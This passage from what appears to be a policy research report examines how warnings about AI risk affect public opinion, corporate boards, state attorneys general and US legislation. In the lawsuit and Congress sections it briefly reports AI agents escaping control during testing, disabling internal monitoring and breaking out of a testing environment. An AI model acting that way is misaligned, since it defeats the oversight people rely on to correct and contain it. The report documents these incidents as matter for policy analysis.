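Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed their answers, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. The article quoting Hawking gave the same warning but had no clear effect. The difference could be due to the messenger or to chance, since Zhang and Dafoe estimated six effects with about 500 people in each group.

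The experiment can't show how the words "arms race" affect people's answers, because the control group read them too. Its more useful finding is that people did not see cooperating with China and investing more in military AI as alternatives. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports a correlation of −0.05 between support for the two policies, so someone who wanted cooperation was about as likely as anyone else to want more military investment. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that a warning about the race needs to explain how investing in military AI makes cooperation harder.

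Later polls also show mixed views. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Yet in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Of the two polls, only Change Research's asked people to choose between stricter rules and US leadership.

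Later tests of the race message are few and weak. America's New Majority Project, which does conservative polling, asked people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The share who wanted the fastest possible development rose by 14 points to 33%. But the poll had no control group, and people who are asked the same question again after hearing about a threat can easily guess the expected answer.

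A stronger experiment tested competitive pressure instead of wording. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, as did a taste for risk. All the players were in a race, so the study doesn't show how people react to merely hearing one described. Still, it suggests that the claim "we are losing" may weaken support for safety rules more than the word "race" does. Politicians already use both. For example, Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), called for outrunning China instead of adopting European-style rules.

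## Legal duty, liability and regulation in the boardroom

Advocates who compare AI with medicines or nuclear weapons are mostly asking governments to act. Company directors cannot sign treaties or issue product licenses, and they usually judge a danger by what it could cost the company. People who warn boards about AI therefore tend to talk about lawsuits, fines and the directors' own legal duties.

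One randomised experiment suggests that such warnings change managers' plans. The evidence on directors comes from surveys, company filings and court cases, which show many new committees and policies but few known cases of a board cancelling an AI project or spending more on safety.

### What a board decides

Shareholders elect directors to supervise a company's executives, who run the business day to day. A warning about AI could affect each of the board's main tasks.

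| Task | What a warning could change |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Whether the company relies on AI for a critical service |
| Budgets | How much it spends on testing, security and staff |
| Oversight | Which committee receives reports on AI, and what counts as urgent |
| Executives' pay | Whether the chief executive's bonus depends on safety as well as growth |

All of these are binding decisions, the last step of the outcome ladder, but outsiders can observe few of them. Companies publish pay policies, an annual list of risks and charters setting out each committee's responsibilities. They rarely publish the budget for testing an AI system or their reasons for abandoning one.

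### The duty to oversee

Many large US companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide much of the law on directors' duties. The leading precedent on oversight is the 1996 Caremark case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for reporting problems to them, according to *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), a guide for boards by the law firm Akin Gump.

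Directors can breach this duty in two ways. If a bank lets an AI system approve loans, its directors would breach the duty by never arranging to be told about serious failures, or by knowingly ignoring reports that the system was unlawfully rejecting black applicants. Directors who read the reports, asked questions and chose a poor remedy would normally not be liable, because courts do not punish honest mistakes of business judgment.

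Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. The courts count a conscious failure of oversight as disloyalty, so a director could have to pay for one personally. Shareholders enforce the duty by suing on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company rather than to the people harmed, such as rejected applicants. A danger to the public therefore matters in such a case only if it also harms the company.

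These claims are very hard to win. According to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), the judge who decided Caremark called them "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Two cases about Boeing show what directors can do to protect themselves. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed hundreds of people in 2018 and 2019, shareholders accused the board of failing to oversee safety. The court let the claim proceed, and it ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind.

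In response to the crashes, Boeing's board had created an aerospace safety committee, among other reforms (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026)). In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing plane above Portland, Oregon. Shareholders sued again, citing dozens of alleged "red flags", signs of trouble the directors should have acted on. On 13 August 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, holding that the board had set up robust reporting and exercised business judgment (Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026)).

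The two accidents differed greatly, so the committee may not fully explain the different outcomes. Still, a lawyer could fairly tell a board that a reporting system protects directors even when the product fails. This should worry advocates who want less danger, because a board can meet its legal duty by receiving good reports about a risk and then accepting it.

Few oversight claims reach trial. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) describes one about Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker with a food safety failure. The trial finished in March after more than a decade of litigation. Several days of testimony raised doubts about how the company had monitored red flags, but Bloomberg Law still thought the directors would very probably win.

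No Delaware court had decided an AI oversight claim by mid-May 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). But courts expect more of directors when a risk is "mission-critical", as food safety is for an ice-cream maker (Akerman, *Operational AI Washing*). By that reasoning, losing control of an AI agent is a mission-critical risk for a company that develops agents, but not for a furniture maker that uses a chatbot to write advertisements.

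Shareholders have sued the directors of Alphabet and Apple in California over AI. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* and *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describe complaints that the companies unlawfully trained AI on other people's work. These suits rest on existing laws and on costs the companies may soon have to pay, and a shareholder who sued over the risk of extinction would have neither.

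### Telling managers about regulation

The best experiment on legal warnings in business tested managers, not directors. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, surveyed more than a thousand US managers online. They randomly assigned some to read about one kind of AI regulation and compared them with a control group. The table gives the four messages and the changes that the researchers describe in their own summary, Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*

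| Message | Example in the message | Importance of safety | Intended use of AI | Budget share for AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A possible general law | Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress | Rose | Fell | Up 2–3 points |
| Rules from the manager's own industry regulator | Food and Drug Administration for healthcare | Rose | Fell | Up 2–3 points |
| Laws that already apply to AI | Injury, labour and civil rights law | Rose | Fell | Up 2–3 points |
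| Data privacy law | California Consumer Privacy Act | Rose | Fell | No such rise reported |

Managers rated the importance of safety, privacy, bias, transparency and job losses. They also gave the number of business processes, from 0 to 10 or more, in which they would adopt AI the following year, which averaged about 3.4. They then divided an imaginary AI budget among six kinds of spending.

All four messages raised the importance managers gave to safety, but none raised the importance they gave to job losses. Results for the other three issues were less consistent. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that managers respond to dangers they can measure, and accidents are easier to count than unfair decisions. Another explanation is that the law makes companies pay for accidents but rarely forbids them to replace workers with software.

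The message about existing laws is the most interesting of the four because it described no new danger or rule. Managers who read it learned, at most, that a court could already hold their company responsible, yet they rated safety higher and planned to use less AI. If directors respond the same way, an adviser could influence a board without predicting what Congress will do.

The extra money for strategy came mainly out of the budgets for training current staff and buying AI software. On an AI budget of $10 million, an increase of two to three percentage points is $200,000 to $300,000, added to an average of about $1.5 million. The budget line was for an AI strategy that fits the company's business strategy, not for safety, and a manager could spend the money on consultants who find a cheaper way to comply. Managers who read about regulation also planned to hire more managers, but not more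 technical workers.

The researchers compared all four messages with the same control group. If that group happened to contain managers who cared little about safety, all four messages would seem to raise concern, so four similar results are weaker evidence than four separate experiments. The researchers also compared legal information only with no legal information. They gave no one an accident story or a scientist's warning, so the study cannot establish that legal messages work better than others.

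These were also stated intentions, and nobody checked whether the managers adopted less AI the next year. The study came out in April 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a routine subject in business. A manager who reads about a lawsuit may cancel a project in a questionnaire but not at work, when competitors are already using the software. Directors are even further from the situation the study tested, because they rarely choose software for a business process and can ask a lawyer what a new law requires before they react to it.

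Whether a fall in adoption makes anyone safer depends on the system. Delaying a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice protects patients, but delaying one that catches doctors' errors may harm them. The fall was larger in smaller firms, which have less money for lawyers. In healthcare and retail, concern about ethical issues rose as adoption plans fell, but the researchers did not find this trade-off in the car and transport industries.

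### How AI gets on to the agenda

AI often seems to reach boards through legal and security problems. Bruno Sbardellini Cossi of the development lender IDB Invest, writing for the corporate governance research institute ECGI, described a survey of 263 directors in Latin America and the Caribbean who together sit on more than 700 boards. The directors reported that AI most often reached them through cybersecurity incidents, regulatory compliance or risk reviews. Far fewer boards regularly discussed it as a way to change the business. The directors rated the strategic depth of their discussions of technology and AI at just under six on a ten-point scale.

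Only a third of the directors had any training in AI, and they felt just modestly better prepared. Directors reported much deeper discussions where the board had regular time for AI, a specialised committee, outside experts or clear rules about which problems to escalate. Sbardellini Cossi concludes that the main problem is how boards organise their work rather than their limited knowledge of technology. That may be right, but boards that already took AI seriously would also be more likely to set up a committee.

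US directors' answers were more mixed in Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*. Of 104 directors of public companies, 45% expected AI to affect board discussions of cybersecurity and data over the next year, 41% expected it to affect strategy, and 37% risk and compliance. With so few respondents, chance could explain the order. Directors on a dedicated risk committee mentioned risk and compliance twice as often as others (63% against 31%), but the percentages imply that only about 19 of the 104 sat on such a committee.

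About 30% of these directors had used generative AI to summarise board papers or meeting materials. These summaries could omit a safety researcher's warning even when management had left it in the papers.

A survey of executives suggests which AI risks companies treat as their own. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) covers the survey of 130 executives, most of them at US public companies. Asked which AI risks were most significant to their company, 58% chose cybersecurity and data breaches, 33% privacy and 27% legal liability. In the same survey, 75% expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years. Yet Morrison (2026) reports in *AI Governance* that workforce risks ranked well below legal and security risks.

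The two answers are consistent if executives see lost jobs as a problem for society and a data breach as a problem for the company. The message about jobs that did best with the American public may therefore do badly in a boardroom, unless advocates can point to a strike, a lawsuit or a shortage of skilled staff.

"Loss of control" can mean something different to a director than to an AI safety researcher. *AI's Risk-Reward Reckoning Hits the Boardroom*, advice to boards from the consultancy Korn Ferry, uses the phrase to describe a company that depends on an AI model but controls neither the supplier nor the rules on who may use the model. A board warned about loss of control by a safety researcher could therefore misunderstand and promise to sign a second supplier.

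### What companies disclose and what directors know

US public companies must list their main risks in an annual filing called a Form 10-K. Among companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest ones, the share that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to the release for The Conference Board's *From Principles to Practice*, a report based on disclosures up to December 2025. Many articles still repeat an earlier figure of 72% (The Conference Board, 2025), which only counted disclosures up to mid-August.

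A company has a good reason to list a risk whatever its directors think, since investors who lose money may sue if it left the risk out. Even such a large rise therefore doesn't prove that boards have accepted the warnings. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) concedes that drafting these lists is "inherently defensive", but argues that the choice of risks is still informative. *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025) reports that companies mentioned damage to their reputation most often. On the outcome ladder, disclosing a risk in a filing is closer to concern than to a decision.

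Directors' AI expertise has grown much more slowly. The Conference Board reports that disclosure of AI expertise among S&P 500 directors rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while technology expertise rose from 20% to 51%. It is unclear from the wording whether the 2.7% refers to directors or companies. If it refers to directors, and a typical board has about 11, then roughly 150 directors have AI expertise, enough for nearly a third of the companies to have one. If it refers to companies, only 13 or 14 have such a director.

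Other counts are far higher. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* reports that 68% of S&P 500 companies have at least one AI-skilled outside director, based on data from June 2026. Half a year of recruitment cannot explain the gap, so the two counts must use very different definitions of expertise. One might include directors who once ran a software company, and the other only those who have worked on AI. People can therefore cite whichever figure suits them, such as a director using the 68% to reassure investors or a consultant using the 2.7% to sell training.

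Among the 130 executives, 23% considered their board highly fluent in AI, 51% moderately fluent and 25% barely or not at all. Only 21% planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise. A board overseeing AI needs someone who can tell when management's answer is incomplete, though that person doesn't have to be a machine-learning engineer.

Boards' oversight of AI has changed faster than their expertise, at least formally. According to EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), 48% of the companies studied named AI as part of the board's oversight of risk, up from 16% a year earlier. Korn Ferry identifies these as Fortune 100 companies and reports that the share assigning AI to a particular committee rose from 11% in 2024 to 40%. Of the directors who answered a different survey in 2026, 45% reported that their audit committees had added AI to their charters.

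These charter changes are real decisions, and they plausibly follow from a stated risk. But a charter only determines who will discuss AI. An audit committee that mainly checks the accounts may add AI to a full agenda and give it ten minutes a quarter.

Smaller companies have disclosed much less. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that only 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8%, disclosed board-level oversight of AI. If 83% of the S&P 500 disclosed AI as a risk, that is about 415 companies. Even if all 245 were among them, at least 170 named the risk without telling investors that the board oversees it. Some of those boards may oversee AI without disclosing it, and ISS may have counted more strictly than EY.

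### Investors and insurers

Investors can press a board in ways that a safety organisation cannot, because they elect it. In its 2026 guidelines, Glass Lewis, a firm that advises large shareholders on how to vote, asks companies that develop or use AI to explain the board's role and how directors stay informed. In December 2025, according to Akin Gump, a committee that advises the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe any board oversight and report AI's material effects on the business.

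All of these requests are for information, so a company could meet every one of them and still take the same risks. However, a board with no oversight may set some up to avoid the embarrassment of disclosing that it has none.

In a survey that Korn Ferry cites, institutional investors with $55 trillion in assets asked for more insight into both the risks of AI and the returns companies expect from it. A Korn Ferry partner says boards outside the technology industry now mostly ask when AI will raise profits. In Corporate Board Member's survey, 27% of directors thought their company was adopting AI too slowly. A director who hears about both risk and return may decide the larger danger is falling behind competitors.

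Insurance affects the same calculation. Akin Gump advises boards to ask whether their cyber policies cover breaches that involve AI, and to consider buying more cover. Suppose an AI failure would cost a company $200 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected annual loss is $2 million. A safeguard that halves the probability would reduce that loss by $1 million, so an uninsured company should buy it if it costs $600,000 a year.

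If an insurer pays 90% of any loss, the company saves only $100,000 by halving the risk, so the safeguard no longer looks worthwhile. The insurer can restore the incentive by charging less to companies that have the safeguard, or by refusing to cover AI at all. An exclusion in next year's policy may persuade a finance director more than any warning, because it comes with a date and a sum of money, though some companies will accept the risk.

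Liability also gives boards too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $5 billion runs an AI system with a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm to the public is $500 million, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $5 million. A board that considered only the company's losses would reject a $10 million safeguard that the public would pay for. Legal liability is also a poor way to describe the danger of extinction to a board, because nobody would be left to sue.

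### Attorneys general and AI developers

The clearest attempts to attach legal consequences to a stated danger involve OpenAI. In September 2025, after Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI over his suicide, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to its board about harm to children. Later that month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by the company's response and thought it was working urgently on changes, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The changes under discussion included parental controls and a way to predict users' ages.

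The response was quick and concerned the product itself, not just a committee. But OpenAI was also facing the family's lawsuit and heavy press coverage, so the letter may have made little difference.

Bonta's tone changed after the Hugging Face attack. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He alleges that the company endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, and misled people about its precautions. The complaint also states that OpenAI officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants a judge to declare OpenAI's practices a public nuisance and order the company to change them and give up the resulting profits (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered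 changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. OpenAI took those measures before the suit, so the suit cannot have prompted them, though the attorney general's investigation may have.

The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. If each Californian the company misled counted as a violation, and there were ten million of them, the total would be $25 billion. The order to change its practices could matter more to the board than either sum, since it might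 limit how the company trains and tests models.

In Bonta's complaint, prosecutors also use OpenAI's own warnings against it. They argue that the company had spoken about AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years and therefore knew the danger. Boone reports that they also cite its disclosure that agents had disabled internal monitoring. A director of another AI company could conclude that it should fix the problems staff report, because a plaintiff may later read the reports. The director could also conclude that it is easier to write less down and promise less in public. The oversight duty discourages keeping fewer records, since a board with no reports has no defence, but it does not stop a company from making vaguer promises.

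Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, naming its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant and accusing the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). An executive who may have to pay personally has a stronger reason to act on a warning than one whose company would pay. After the Hugging Face attack, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states, including Texas and Pennsylvania, asked OpenAI to stop the kind of tests that had led to the attack until it could show that it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General (2026)). Like campaigners for a pause, the attorneys general described a danger and demanded a halt, but they can also sue.

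## From hearings to bills

Attorneys general can sue under existing laws, but legislators usually have to write new ones, and in the process they question witnesses, give speeches and publish drafts. Readers can use this record to trace a description of AI risk from a witness's testimony to a senator's remarks and sometimes to the text of a bill. The US record runs from Senate hearings in 2023 to three proposals for regulating the most advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026.

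### What senators did with a warning of extinction

In May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, accurately quoted Altman's earlier warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He immediately reinterpreted it as a warning about his own biggest nightmare, suggesting that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs".

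The subcommittee met again on 25 July, two months after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell warned that nobody knows how to control machines that match or exceed people in every relevant way, and that building them would create risks "up to and including human extinction". He told the senators that the danger is a machine's competence, as it is for a chess player who faces a stronger program, and that films mislead people by making consciousness the problem.

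This time Blumenthal repeated the warning. He spoke of "potentially even human extinction" and called the witnesses' views fact-based. He also made them more vivid by describing an AI that might decide on its own to develop a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply. But he overstated the witnesses' agreement when he said they all thought superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. Bengio replied that it could also take a couple of decades.

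Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, named his priorities as "workers, kids, consumers, and national security". His idea of a dystopia was a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI and acted as governments. Amodei had warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people make biological weapons, and had also recommended securing the supply of computer chips. Hawley asked about the chips, and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced ones. Amodei tried to redirect the question, saying he also worried about American technology ending up in the wrong hands.

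The senators took up remedies more readily than the reasoning behind them. Russell had proposed a kill switch that must operate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself, and compulsory recalls of systems that break the rules. Blumenthal admitted that AI spreading like a virus seemed like science fiction, but still asked whether the law should require "safety brakes". He also wanted a new agency, licences for high-risk development and independent audits. He ruled out a pause because companies were in a gold rush.

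Two years later Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill together. It would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests would cover loss of control, so Russell's main concern reached the text of a bill. Congress had not voted on it by September 2026.

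Congress did pass other measures on AI. Kiri Wagstaff advised Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024, and her *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026) lists provisions from those years on the government's own use of AI, for example in Navy shipyards and airports. None of them regulated AI. The clearest restriction on her list is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or computer-generated, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them on request. The Act had three advantages that a law on extinction risk lacks: identifiable victims, a simple remedy, and few legislators who wanted to defend the other side.

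### A House roundtable in April 2026

On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. A news report that the Office of Rep. Dave Min reposted, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), gives the concerns of eight members:

| Member | Concern or interest |
|---|---|
| James Walkinshaw (Democrat) | Federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data |
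| William Timmons (Republican) | Pornography made from someone's likeness |
| John McGuire (Republican) | An AI system with moral objections blocking a military strike |
| Yassamin Ansari (Democrat) | The use of AI in the war with Iran, and its energy use |
| Dave Min (Democrat) | "A revolution on our hands" if Congress ignores AI's effects |
| Maxwell Frost (Democrat) | Congress failing to act until "the house is on fire" |
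| Eric Burlison (Republican) | How a district can attract AI firms |
| Eli Crane (Republican) | Whether the AI race means "engineering our own destruction" |

In 2023 the witnesses raised the risk of human extinction. In 2026 a Republican member and former Navy SEAL asked about it. Robert Atkinson, a witness who founded a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us, though he wanted serious government funding for safety research. Many members were also worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities the company had recently announced.

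The change may be due more to the witnesses than to the members. The Senate subcommittee had invited two scientists known for warning about loss of control, while the House invited companies that use AI. The reporter also chose whom to quote. Still, the shared anxiety in the table did little to settle what Congress should do, because nearly everyone wanted it to act but each would have needed a different bill.

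### How federal documents absorbed ethical concerns

Daniel Schiff, who ran the email experiment on state legislators with Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, measured this kind of substitution in a larger body of text. For *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), he read 63 documents on AI that the US government published between 2016 and 2020, nearly all from the executive branch. They ran to about 2,300 pages, and he labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions and frames they contained.

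Of the 63 documents, 59 discussed innovation, 57 discussed ethics and 37 discussed competition with other countries. But when Schiff counted which frame each document used most, innovation led in 40, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. A typical strategy mentioned fairness or civil rights in its introduction and then devoted its detailed proposals to research funding, data and worker training.

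The documents also presented ethical problems as economic ones. The Department of Commerce noted in 2020 that people who suspected an AI system of bias might be slow to accept and adopt it. This makes the problem slow adoption, which a campaign to reassure the public would solve as well as a fairer system would. Schiff found the same pattern with privacy, safety and transparency, which agencies often valued because they build trust and so speed up the use of AI. The most common problem in the 63 documents was the need to realise AI's benefits.

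About 96% of the events the documents cited as reasons to act were traditional, such as technical advances or moves by rival countries. The documents rarely mentioned events that embarrassed the industry, such as wrongful arrests and biased hiring software, even though these were in the news. They also almost never mentioned public warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

Schiff offers three possible explanations. Officials may reject remedies that conflict with their values, such as redistributing wealth, and they may prefer problems with a technical fix. Agencies also tend to interpret broad ethical goals through their usual work, so the road safety agency will take on the safety of self-driving cars but not social inequality. The first explanation would apply most clearly to warnings about advanced AI, since a proposal to stop building a technology conflicts with the goal of leading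 in it. However, Schiff labelled the paragraphs alone, and another reader might have distinguished differently between "safety" as an ethical goal and as a selling point.

### When public discussion came before Congress's

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) asked whether members of Congress follow the public's lead on AI. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI and the 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress posted from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to sort them into tweets about innovation, ethics and international competition.

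Tweets about AI were growing overall, so the public's and Congress's counts could rise together even if neither influenced the other. Time-series methods account for this by first predicting each series from its own past. If Congress has lately posted about seven AI tweets a week, the best guess for next week is about seven. The researcher then checks whether the public's tweets help explain the weeks when Congress posted more or fewer than its history predicted.

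The table shows how many more tweets Congress posted in weeks when the public's tweeting was one standard deviation higher, roughly the size of a typical fluctuation.

| Subject of the tweets | Congress's weekly average | Extra tweets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | +22% |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | +20% |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | +13% (not significant) |
| International competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | +4% (not significant) |

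These figures compare tweets from the same week, so they cannot show which group's attention changed first. Schiff therefore also predicted each group's tweets from what the public, Congress and the *New York Times* had published in the previous two weeks. The public's tweets still helped predict Congress's, on both AI in general and innovation, and explained 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. Congress's tweets did not help predict the public's.

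Schiff concludes that the public influences policymakers' attention only when it discusses AI's economic side, but the data support a weaker claim. The effect for ethics was 0.20 tweets smaller than the effect for innovation, and the published significance levels imply a standard error of about 0.26 for that difference, so chance could easily produce it. With only 413 congressional tweets about ethics in three years, the study could have missed a real effect for ethics.

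The public's tweets could also come before legislators' tweets without causing them. For example, a product launch might prompt enthusiasts to tweet on Monday and a senator's press office to tweet the following week. Schiff warns about such outside influences. The people who used #AI before 2020 were probably more like trade fair attendees than the electorate, and only 5–8% of their tweets concerned ethics.

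In Congress, by contrast, the share of AI tweets about ethics rose from almost nothing to about half over the three years. Something other than the hashtag's users must have caused most of that rise. The study is better evidence about method than about how Congress now reacts to warnings, because tweets measure only attention, the lowest step of the outcome ladder, and the study period ended before ChatGPT was released.

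### Two California bills with the same author

In California, state senator Scott Wiener took two bills on the same subject to Governor Gavin Newsom, so comparing them gives a closer look at a binding decision. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
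| Danger it defined | "Critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack | "Catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Write one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
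| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Hinton, Bengio and Russell publicly supported SB 1047 as a minimum precaution against catastrophe. Opponents, including OpenAI and many investors, described it as a threat to start-ups and to developers who share their models freely. It may be too simple to say that warnings of catastrophe failed in 2024 and arguments for transparency succeeded in 2025.

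In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, but he objected to the bill's approach. He said it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security", and ignored whether anyone used a model in a risky setting. SB 53 still addressed the danger, since its duties depend on a definition of catastrophic risk.

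Much else changed between the two bills. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts, one of whose leaders had opposed the bill. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, and Wiener based SB 53 on it. The new bill reserved its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which addressed the complaint about start-ups. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, after giving SB 1047 only guarded approval. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the federal government had also come to oppose state regulation of advanced AI, while state bills were converging on published safety frameworks.

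The word "transparency" may have helped SB 53 pass, but the bill was also weaker than SB 1047, and most companies would rather publish a plan than submit to an audit. To measure the word's effect, researchers would have to show each legislator the text of SB 53 with or without "transparency" in the title, chosen at random.

Two later California laws include some of what SB 53 left out, but neither requires a kill switch. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September 2026 Newsom had signed SB 813, under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

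### Congress before and after the Hugging Face attack

The main House bill of 2026 was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the attack. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept a federal law that overrode state laws. LawAI reports that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed and wrote that the developer's announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her.

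Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft came a few weeks after Illinois passed its own safety bill and the White House issued an order on AI security, so state action may have added to the pressure for federal legislation.

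On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements for large developers: risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. In a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Republican Erin Houchin said that "just this week" an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. She called it exactly the kind of incident that should not stay behind closed doors.

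The attack cannot have inspired the bill, which was first drafted seven weeks earlier. It gave the sponsors a better argument for the bill, and perhaps a better time to introduce it. Houchin also promised that guardrails would help America "stay ahead of our adversaries", and Obernolte promised that the country would remain the global leader in AI. Six years earlier, Schiff had found that federal agencies justified ethics in the same way.

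The next surge came in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might lead to human extinction. LaCasse relays a report that his resignation was the main motive for a Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating with Republicans Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had taken through committee in the previous Congress. A Senate draft described that week in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would have given AI companies a legal duty to take care, allowed the government to block unsafe models and overridden state laws.

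Members who agreed that something had gone wrong then proposed quite different things:

- **Emergency shutdown.** Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted a kill switch in powerful models. So did the Republican senator John Kennedy, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.
- **Government testing.** Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their 2025 bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported. Hawley also sent Altman 16 questions about the attack.
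- **Prohibition.** Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).
- **Self-regulation.** Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He would let companies slow down if they wished, but he opposed a moratorium because America would "lose our edge to China".

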